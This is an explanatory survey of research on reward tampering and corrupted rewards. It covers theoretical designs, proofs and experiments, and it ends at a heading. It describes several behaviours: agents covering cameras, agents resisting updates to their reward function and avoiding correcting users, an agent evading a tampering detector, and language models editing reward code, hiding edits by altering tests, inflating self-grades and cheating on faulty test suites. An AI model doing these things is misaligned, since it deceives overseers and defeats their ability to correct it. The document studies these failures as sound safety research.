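A process for learning a reward function can fail even if the agent cannot shift the odds of which function it learns. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process unriggable and give a chess example. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to earn a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. Each function still has a 50 percent chance, so the average reward function stays the same. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is far easier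 than winning.

One remedy is to base the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward is described in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that description itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing the description itself.

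In the grid world, this agent used the answer that the mother would give if it walked straight to her. It did at least as well as the standard agent in every version of the experiment. However, the researchers had defined the mother's answer as the correct one, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

The remedy also makes it harder for people to correct mistakes. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it in the imagined situation. Even an agent that cannot choose what it learns may take undesirable steps to learn it faster, such as interrogating its user.

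### Scoring futures with the present reward function

A different design removes the motive to rewrite a reward function, whether or not the agent learned that function from people. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could change any part of their own code. An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the sum of the reward signals it will receive. Leaving out the discount factor, this is

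f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

where f₁ is the reward function in use at the next step and x₁ is what the sensors will report to it then. Schmidhuber's alternative is an agent that predicts what will happen and scores it with the function it has now, f₀:

f₀(x₁) + f₀(x₂) + f₀(x₃) + …

The difference matters only if the reward function can change. Suppose an office has 12 messes, and a cleaning robot's reward function gives a point for every mess that disappears from one camera picture to the next. For the next hour, the robot can clean, which would remove eight messes. It can rewrite its reward function to give 1,000 points an hour whatever the camera shows, and stand still. Or it can cover the camera, which makes all 12 messes disappear from the picture.

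| Plan | Messes removed | Total of future reward signals | Predicted pictures scored by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Rewrite the function and stand still | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Cover the camera | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises its future reward signals rewrites its reward function. A robot that scores its predictions with its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting it, because the pictures would show the same 12 messes all hour and the present function gives no points for that. It also has no reason to overwrite the stored reward, because its calculation doesn't use that number.

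The robot can still earn 12 points by covering the camera, because the current reward function would award them for the pictures that follow. The function receives only pictures, and the robot interferes before they reach it. The robot could then uncover the lens and cover it again to earn another 12 points.

The new design may also give the robot a reason to stop its owners from changing the function. Suppose they plan to install a new one tomorrow that deducts points for discarding papers. A robot that takes this into account predicts that it will clean more cautiously after the update and remove fewer messes. That would score lower under its present function, so it has a reason to prevent the update. A robot that plans as if its present function will guide all its future actions has no such reason.

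Everitt and colleagues worked out the best strategy for each design in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An agent that maximises future signals sets the function to reward both objects and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function and anticipates changes to it avoids the user and those squares, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores future changes does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds as intended.

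Which of the two versions is better depends on what the designers fear more. An agent that protects its reward function resists changes by its owners as well as by hackers. An agent that ignores future changes to the function is easier to correct, but Everitt and Hutter point out that a correction may come too late. If the agent has already built helpers to do its work, correcting the agent does not correct the helpers.

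The argument also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design is also difficult to put into practice because the agent has to predict events separately from their rewards. Many common algorithms, including Q-learning, learn the value of actions directly from rewards without an explicit model of the world, and in 2018 Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to build the design without such a model.

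### Removing the motive to cover the camera

One remedy is to give the reward function the full record of the robot's actions and observations. It can then withhold points when the command to put a cloth over the lens comes just before a blank picture. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the job, because the function only has to reward the robot for as long as it follows that exact policy. But anyone who could write such a function could program the robot to follow the policy directly. A useful function would have to recognise every way of fooling the camera while leaving the robot free to find better ways of cleaning.

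In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed basing the reward on the agent's model of the world instead of on its observations. He used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen and, because he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cared about the dogs, not the sight of them, so he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were. A film on television also deceives the senses, but it only changes a person's ideas about a make-believe world.

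In the cleaning example, the robot's model would still contain 12 messes after it covered the camera, because covering the camera doesn't remove any. Covering the camera would score 0 and cleaning would score 8. The robot would also have a reason to keep the lens clear, since it needs to see the messes to remove them.

Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. The designers write the reward function before the robot has learned its model, so their description of a mess has to match something in a model they haven't seen. The robot will have no goal if the description matches nothing, or the wrong goal if it matches the wrong thing.

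The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, he might shoot himself. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a robot's model could be good enough to keep it from falling down the stairs and still be wrong about which stains it has removed.

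Everitt and colleagues also point out that a model that learns by predicting future observations needs to keep track of hidden messes only if they might become visible again. If the robot covered its camera for good, the messes would never affect another picture, and the model could lose track of them without making a wrong prediction. In their example, the agent can later remove the false images from its view, so its model needs to keep track of what is really there.

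The reward function must also change when the model changes how it stores beliefs. For example, one version of the model might store 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old format would then reward the robot for a dirty floor.

Human feedback is another defence. If people can see that the floor is dirty, they can retrain the reward function to give blank pictures a low reward. The robot must then either clean or find a new trick. Everitt and Hutter think this greatly weakens the motive to cover the camera, depending on how fast the reward function learns and how easily the robot can keep fooling it. But human feedback also gives the robot a reason to influence the people who give it. Decoupled feedback (judgements about situations other than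 the one the agent is in) is meant to address this problem.

Giving the reward function its own camera may help if the robot cannot reach that camera. If it can, the robot has a stronger motive to tamper than it would with a shared camera, because it can cover the separate one without blinding itself.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that designers can combine several of these methods, for example by applying the current reward function to the agent's model of the world. If their assumptions hold, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward. It could still exploit a badly chosen reward function, since none of these methods helps designers decide what to reward.

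### Ideal maximisers and trained agents

All these results about motives describe ideal maximisers, which always choose the plan with the highest expected score. Ring and Orseau's agents consider every computable environment that fits their experience, which no real computer could do. Such an agent uses the delusion box as soon as it calculates that doing so has the highest expected score, whereas a trial-and-error learner has to come across the box first.

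In the diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent has no motive to rewrite its reward function if no path of arrows leads from an action through that function to the agent's objective. If there is such a path, the agent may have a motive, but the diagram alone cannot establish that it does. For example, an agent gains nothing by rewriting a function that already gives the maximum reward in every situation.

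Everitt and Hutter argue that agents may come closer to the ideal as they become more intelligent, because better reasoning helps them reach their goals. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results about practical systems such as neural networks. Rewarding a robot for mopping may have made it more likely to mop without giving it any plan to get reward by other means. Such a robot might not tamper with an unprotected reward function, so experiments are needed to find out whether trained models seek reward.

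## Can a learner tell a false reward from a true one?

In general, a learner that sees only its rewards cannot tell which of them are false. Everitt and colleagues proved this in a 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, then looked for assumptions and sources of information that make the problem solvable. The proof holds whether the error comes from a broken sensor, a coding bug or an agent that overwrites its own reward.

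### A model of corrupted rewards

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a reward function and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed reward. In their model, all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If a house robot always receives a reward of 1 in the shower, the corruption function there turns every true reward into 1. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, the function leaves the reward unchanged. The robot observes which room it is in and the reward it receives, but not the true reward or the corruption function.

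An agent's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would in the same world. If the best policy earns 90 over 100 steps and the agent earns 30, its regret is 60. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any world the designers consider possible.

### The mirror-image proof

Suppose a robot divides 100 steps between the kitchen and the shower, and observes a reward of 1 in both. In one possible world, the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. In another, the reverse is true. The robot observes the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 70 steps in the kitchen, its regret is 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. However it divides its time, its regret is at least 50 in one of them.

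The general proof pairs every world with a mirror image in the same way.

1. Replace every true reward r with 1−r, and adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. A true reward of 0.9 that the agent observes as 0.4 becomes a true reward of 0.1 that it observes as 0.4.
2. Any policy now behaves identically in both worlds, and on each step its two true rewards add up to 1. If it earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t−G in the mirror world.
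3. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original world, and m the least. The policy that earns least there earns most in the mirror world, namely t−m.
4. The agent's regret is M−G in the original world and (t−m)−(t−G), or G−m, in the mirror world. The two add up to M−m, so at least one of them is (M−m)/2 or more.
5. M−m is the largest regret that any policy could have in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M−m is greatest gives the theorem.

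By the theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum, and often it must be more than half. Suppose ten rooms give the same observed reward, but the true reward is 1 in one room and 0 in the others. An agent that divides its time equally among the rooms gets a tenth of the reward it could, and any other division gets less than that for some choice of the room with the true reward of 1.

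The result holds however intelligent the agent is and however long it learns, but only if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible. It does not show how often real learners mistake a false reward for a true one. Everitt and colleagues did not find the result surprising, since without any limit on corruption the observed reward has no connection with the true one. If designers know the exact connection, they can undo the corruption, as with a verifier whose error rates are known. The useful cases are in between, where designers know something about the errors but not which rewards they affect.

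### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent might do better if it treated the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as the thing to maximise. Such an agent could conclude that the shower's reward is probably false and stay out. Everitt and colleagues tested this under generous assumptions. At most q states are corrupt, and the designers may know that certain states are safe, such as those in the laboratory where they built the robot. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely.

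High true rewards are also common. In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues explain that at least half of the states must have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and at least a third must have 2/3 or more.

Even so, both kinds of agent can fail almost completely when only two states are corrupt. Suppose there are six rooms.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 | Room 6 |
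|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

An agent that maximises observed reward goes to room 6, and so does an agent that treats rewards as evidence and thinks corruption is rare. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, both agents earn 1/6 per step when they could have earned 1, and visiting each room more often doesn't change this. The regret per step is 5/6. With n rooms it is 1−1/n, so with 100 rooms it is 0.99.

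A more suspicious agent might avoid the highest reward and settle in room 5, but it would do just as badly in a possible world where rooms 1 and 5 are the corrupt ones. The argument works for almost any initial beliefs that eventually lead the agent to prefer a single room. The example needs two corrupt rooms because lowering the true reward of room 6 alone would leave two rooms at 1/6, and good rewards would then be too scarce to satisfy the assumption.

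This result concerns the worst case. If the agent's initial beliefs about corruption are accurate, its choice is the best one on average. A designer with good reason to think the swapped world is extremely unlikely might accept the risk, but the rewards can't provide that reason.

### Looking for rewards that jump

A learner might be able to detect false rewards if it knows how true rewards vary from state to state. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while a corrupt one stands out as a spike.

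One test used a grid of 25 tiles where the true reward rises from 6 to 10 on the way to a goal and never changes by more than 1 per tile. Two corners have a true reward of 6, but the agent observes 11. The neighbours of one of these corners show 7 and 6, so its reward differs from theirs by 4 and 5, which is more than the limit allows. The method counts how many other tiles each tile conflicts with by breaking this limit. It marks the tile with the most conflicts as corrupt, then continues down the list until no conflicts remain. During training, it replaces each marked reward with the lowest value that the trusted tiles allow.

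An ordinary learner went straight to a corrupt corner and averaged an observed reward of 73 per attempt, but a true reward of only 48. With the detection method, the same learning algorithm earned a true reward of 64, as much as it earned when it could see the true rewards, though it needed 57,000 attempts instead of about 31,000. It also learned the best policy in a harder grid where corrupt tiles lay on the way to the goal.

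This method works only if designers supply a measure of distance between states that matches the scale of the true reward, which is a strong assumption. It would flag a real treasure in an otherwise empty room as corrupt and accept a false reward that rose gradually over many tiles. It is particularly ill suited to mathematics problems, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

### Observing a reward from somewhere else

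In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If being in the shower corrupts a robot's reward sensor, the robot's only evidence about the shower's reward comes from the corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues studied decoupled feedback, in which an agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether it should be standing in the shower.

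A simple example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. A corrupt state can falsify anything the agent observes there, including reports about the other state.

| | Reported rewards of states 1 and 2, seen from state 1 | Reported rewards of states 1 and 2, seen from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 0, unknown | unknown, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
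| Decoupled feedback | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |

At most one state is corrupt, so with ordinary feedback the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt. Either the 0 observed in state 1 or the 1 observed in state 2 could still be false. With decoupled feedback, both states give the same values for both rewards. Those values could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so they must be correct.

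Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. In the second case, correct reports always outnumber false ones. If q is 2, five reports are enough because at least three are correct and so agree. With four reports, two might be correct and two false, leaving no majority.

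The two-state example has only 2q reports, so it doesn't meet this condition. It works because the reports happen to agree. If they had disagreed, the agent could not have known which to believe.

Once an agent has learned the true rewards, it can use an ordinary learning algorithm, and its average regret falls towards zero. The proof guarantees that the agent will learn the true rewards in finite time, but not quickly. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, the upper limit is about 76 million billion steps. The limit is this high because the proof assumes that the agent wanders at random until it has seen every tile's reward from every tile, and a sensible agent would need far fewer steps.

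### Human actions, stories and careful evaluations

Everitt and colleagues used this condition to compare several ways of teaching an agent what people want.

| Source of information | Where can the agent learn about a given state? | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| A supervisor's actions | Mostly in nearby states | Often not |
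| Stories | Anywhere it can read or hear a story | Plausibly, given enough places |
| Occasional careful evaluation | In a safe place such as the laboratory | Yes, if the place is safe |

Some researchers had argued that an agent learning from a supervisor's actions has no incentive to corrupt its observations, because it uses them only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues answered with an example of a robot that can be in either of two rooms. The supervisor wants it in room 1. When it is there, her actions don't affect where it goes, so it can't learn her preferences from them. When it is in room 2, she tries to send it back and succeeds half the time, but its sensors make every attempt look like an attempt to keep it there.

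The robot can explain this in two ways. Either she prefers room 1 and the robot's sensors are faulty, or she prefers room 2 and manages to keep the robot there only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the robot considers faulty sensors less likely, it concludes that she prefers room 2 and stays there for good. Everitt and colleagues note that this example needed a much more elaborate setup than a false reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, so learning from actions may still be less vulnerable.

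The paper concludes that stories and careful evaluation can solve the problem under "reasonably realistic assumptions". This is convincing for sensor errors, which depend on where the agent is, but much less convincing for errors in the information itself. If every story in a collection glorifies revenge, the agent will get the same wrong answer wherever it reads them. Likewise, an evaluator who mistakes a shiny floor for a clean one will make the same mistake in the laboratory. The paper acknowledges that biased stories and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions, and it recommends combining several sources, which would work only if the sources made different mistakes.

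### Rewards made of movable blocks

Three years later, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) tested decoupled feedback in *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent can physically interfere with its reward. No reward reaches the agent directly. The computer represents each reward by the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent receives whatever distance is measured there. Pushing one block changes the next reward, and pushing the other changes every reward that follows. They proposed the environment as a "unit test" for learning methods before anyone uses them where tampering is possible.

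The accompanying experiments appear in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door. Taking the large apple ends the attempt, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

The proposed remedy, decoupled approval, relies on a supervisor who scores how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

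Suppose the agent chooses between taking an apple, which has a true approval of 1, and pushing a block, which has a true approval of 0. Pushing the block adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, it observes 1 for the apple and 10 for the block, so it learns to push the block.

Now suppose the agent asks about an independently chosen action and pushes the block half the time. Whichever action it asks about, the feedback is too high by 5 on average. It observes an average of 6 for the apple and 5 for the block. The difference between these averages is correct even though both are too high, so the agent chooses the apple and avoids the false reward without ever identifying it.

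Uesato and colleagues proved that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the feedback about every action. Q-learning needs a further correction because its policy changes during training. When the policy favours pushing the block, the agent pushes the block more often and also asks about pushing it more often, so inflated feedback again becomes associated with the block. The correction gives more weight to questions the agent rarely asks. In 100 runs of a small test problem, the agent preferred the right action most of the time in 98 percent of runs with the correction and 15 percent without it.

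In the apple task, Uesato and colleagues counted an attempt as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
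| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent that receives the true reward directly gains nothing by touching the blocks, so its 6 percent rate measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval reached the same rate with policy gradients, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action.

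Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that maximises only the approval of its next action has no reason to walk across the room to a block, although it may throw one that lies in its path. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Each figure is an average of only two training runs. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a human judge.

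Testing a tampering detector only on agents that weren't trained against it can make it look more reliable than it is. The detector, a neural network trained on examples of tampering, caught every tampering attempt by an agent it hadn't seen before. But another agent, trained against the detector, learned to move between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of attempts.

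Decoupled approval can fail when an action makes the supervisor think better of that action in particular, for example by showing her an advertisement for it. If this adds 10 to the feedback about the action whenever the agent has just taken it, and the agent takes it 1 percent of the time, the average feedback about it rises by only 0.1. An honest action with a lead of 1 stays ahead unless the agent takes the advertised action at least 10 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method would still work if such actions were rare, but did not prove it. Another weakness is that the supervisor has to judge actions whose results she never sees.

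### Approval for language models

A later method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), drops the decoupling but keeps the short-sighted learning. The paper distinguishes single-step reward hacking from multi-step reward hacking, where an early step prepares a false reward for a later one. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, not from the rewards that follow.

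In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for writing tests that covered the task well. Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers. If every test uses a prime, each test is correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were too easy. Its observed reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower observed reward but wrote much better programs. MONA did not require anyone to notice that tests were too easy, because the reward for the finished program had no influence on how the model learned to write tests. The model therefore gained nothing by making them easy.

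This protection depends on how the overseer forms her estimate. If she looks at how the program turned out before approving the tests, easy tests can again bring the agent more reward. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead her with a single persuasive action, which MONA cannot prevent. The method can also discourage good actions that the overseer mistakes for bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had thought it a blunder would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

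### Choosing at random among high rewards

When an agent has no information except its rewards, it can reduce the danger of a false reward by not aiming for the highest one. Jessica Taylor proposed this approach, called quantilisation, in 2016. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least some threshold δ (delta), picks one of them at random and stays there. If the shower is one of twenty such states, the robot has only a one in twenty chance of ending up in it.

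Everitt and colleagues derived a limit on the regret of such an agent under the assumptions of the six-room example. Suppose there are n states and at most q are corrupt. Because good rewards are plentiful, at least (1−δ)n states pass the threshold. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, while the others have a true reward of exactly δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least

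δ × (1 − q/((1−δ)n))

A higher threshold increases the reward in the good states but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which makes both factors equal to 1 − √(q/n). Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 1 state in 25 is corrupt, the square root of that fraction is 0.2 and the best threshold is 0.8. At least five states pass the threshold, so the agent has at least a four in five chance of picking an uncorrupted one. Its expected true reward is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and its regret is at most 0.36. An agent that maximises observed reward could have a regret of 0.96. If only 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the upper limit on the first agent's regret falls to about 0.06.

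Randomness helps because false rewards are often the highest ones, and a maximiser seeks out the states with the highest rewards. If corrupt states offered no higher rewards than others, choosing at random would bring no advantage.

The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good room with a reward of 0.99, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt room where the observed reward is 1. An agent that occasionally takes a random action will almost always land in the corrupt room. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two rooms, so it has an even chance of ending up in the good one.

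### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues compared these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The last row shows the calculated reward an agent would receive if it chose evenly between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile and then stayed there.

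| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning stayed on the corrupt tile almost all the time. With four goal tiles, it averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. The quantilisers had a similar observed reward, but their true reward was between 0.67 and 0.77.

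The agents' results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. We would expect this if four runs in five ended on a goal tile and earned 0.9, and the fifth ended on the corrupt tile and earned nothing, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36. About one agent in five therefore fails completely, even though the average is 0.72, and a designer who deploys a single agent has to accept that risk.

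With one goal tile, the agent chooses between only two tiles, one of them corrupt, so choosing evenly would earn an average true reward of 0.45. That explains part of the drop, but two of the three quantilisers did far worse. All three thresholds are between 0.1 and 0.9, so the same two tiles qualify each time and the results should be about the same. Yet the true reward fell from 0.378 to 0.049 as the threshold rose. At the highest threshold the observed reward was 0.979, which suggests the agent stood on the corrupt tile in nearly every run. The paper doesn't explain this. The program apparently did not choose evenly between the tiles, so the one-goal results are weak evidence about quantilisation as the theorem defines it.

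### How realistic are the assumptions?

Even this small grid doesn't meet the assumption that good rewards are plentiful, which requires about half of the tiles to have a true reward of at least 0.5. At most four of the 25 do. With four goal tiles and a threshold of 0.8, five tiles pass, which happens to be the number the calculation needs. With one goal tile, only two pass, and the guaranteed true reward drops from 0.64 to 0.4. Many real tasks are more like the one-goal grid, because few of the things an agent could do are useful.

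Designers also have to know roughly how many states are corrupt. If they set the threshold at 0.8 because they expect one corrupt state in 25, but five are corrupt, every state that passes might be corrupt and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the best threshold for five corrupt states, the regret could be as high as 0.69.

The formula can give very different guarantees for the same robot and camera, depending on how states are counted. If the robot can block its camera with a cloth in a hundred positions, counting each position as a separate state gives a hundred corrupt states, while ignoring the cloth's position gives only one.

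Most tasks also require an agent to keep moving, so it has to choose among policies instead of places to stay. Picking a high-scoring policy at random may still lead it to a corrupt state, because hundreds of those policies may be different routes to the same one. Everitt and colleagues designed a general quantiliser that picks among policies earning their rewards in separate sets of states. It has to evaluate every fixed policy, and a grid with 25 tiles and five actions has about 300 million billion of them. They described the method as unsuitable for practical use. They speculated that a quantiliser in the boat race could give up about 20 percent of its score and choose from many winning policies, but did not test this.

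Finally, the model assumes that the agent's actions can't change a state's corruption. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when an agent can create corruption, for example by building a delusion box around itself. A robot that carries a photograph of a clean floor can hold it in front of its camera in any room. Every state could then become corrupt, so q would equal n and the limit on regret would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

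## Do current AI systems exploit or tamper with their rewards?

Language models often exploit faulty graders (the programs, models or people that score their work), and they sometimes alter graders they can access. Some also reason about what a grader would reward when they face tasks unlike those in their training. News reports tend to call all three behaviours "reward hacking", but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

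Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs the program on five test lists. The model would exploit the grader (reward gaming) if it stored the five expected answers in the program, and it would alter the grader (reward tampering) if it edited the test file so that every program passes. On an unfamiliar task with no visible tests, the model might still work out what a grader would probably reward and do that instead of what the user asked.

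In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), an agent can cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the test files. The benchmark runs tests the agent has never seen, which can reveal stored answers, and checks whether the test files have changed. It also uses a language model to judge whether the agent cheated. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little.

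### From flattery to the reward code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study by Denison and colleagues, tested whether a language model that learns to game its reward will go on to tamper with it. The researchers trained the model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. In the first, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then tested the model on a final task, not used in training, that gave it access to a mock copy of the code that calculated its reward.

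The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14 percent. In seven of these, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without the special training made no such edits in 100,000 attempts; at the trained model's rate, it would have made about 137. Training the model to behave honestly on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

This is good evidence that gaming can lead to tampering, but the researchers had rewarded gaming at every stage and given the model access to the reward code. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the study, discussed in an interview, AXRP's *39* (2024), whether the reward-editing task was valid. One possible objection is that a model with permission to edit a folder may see changing the reward code as part of its job. That explanation is weaker for the seven cases in which the model altered tests.

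### Models that grade themselves

A model can influence its reward without access to any code if its own opinion of its work determines that reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to summarise news articles, do single-digit arithmetic and judge whether film reviews were positive. They compared three conditions.

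| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

A model that can always give itself the top grade provably earns more reward that way than by honest work, unless honest work already earns the maximum.

The Llama model behaved much as predicted. When it graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right, so a model can inflate its reward and still do some of the task.

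The self-assigned grade for summaries exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition. Only the difference of 0.37 can be attributed to control over the reward. Much of the remaining 0.55 may arise because the outside score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even a good summary scores well below 1 on that measure, so a fair grade for it would look inflated.

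The gap between a model's grade and its outside score can never exceed 1 minus the outside score, so a model that judges 80 percent of film reviews correctly can inflate its grade by at most 0.20. This limit could explain why the gap was only about 0.20 for film reviews, which Africa and Ting take to suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage grade inflation.

As with the rats and their button, the experimenters supplied the means of control. The models did not have to find a flaw or get past a safeguard, and trial and error alone explains the result, since every high grade brought a high reward. The experiment does support the practical rule that a developer who wants a model to assess its own work should keep that assessment out of its reward. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough if the model has information that its grades affect other decisions, such as whether to deploy it.

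### Learning to cheat on tests

Reinforcement learning easily teaches a model to exploit a faulty test suite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, on coding tasks with faulty graders. They tested it on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions ask for the sum of two numbers but a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, a program can pass only by cheating or by making a special case of that input. Training raised the model's cheating rate on one half of the benchmark from 3 to 38 percent.

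They also tested whether a model that had learned a rule against cheating would resist learning to cheat. Before the faulty tasks, they trained copies of the model on a constitution, a document of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. These copies still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

The rule did have some effect on tasks unlike the coding problems, such as writing a thank-you note when told that the grader would count phrases like "grateful". On these tasks, the copies cheated less than the original model did after the same coding training. On the coding tasks, however, monitoring programs caught a smaller share of the copies' cheating.

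Models differ in how readily they learn to exploit their rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for some. When the researchers trained models directly on examples of cheating, GPT-OSS models then cheated on other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Finding no cheating in one model family is therefore weak evidence that another family won't cheat.

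### How often do released models cheat?

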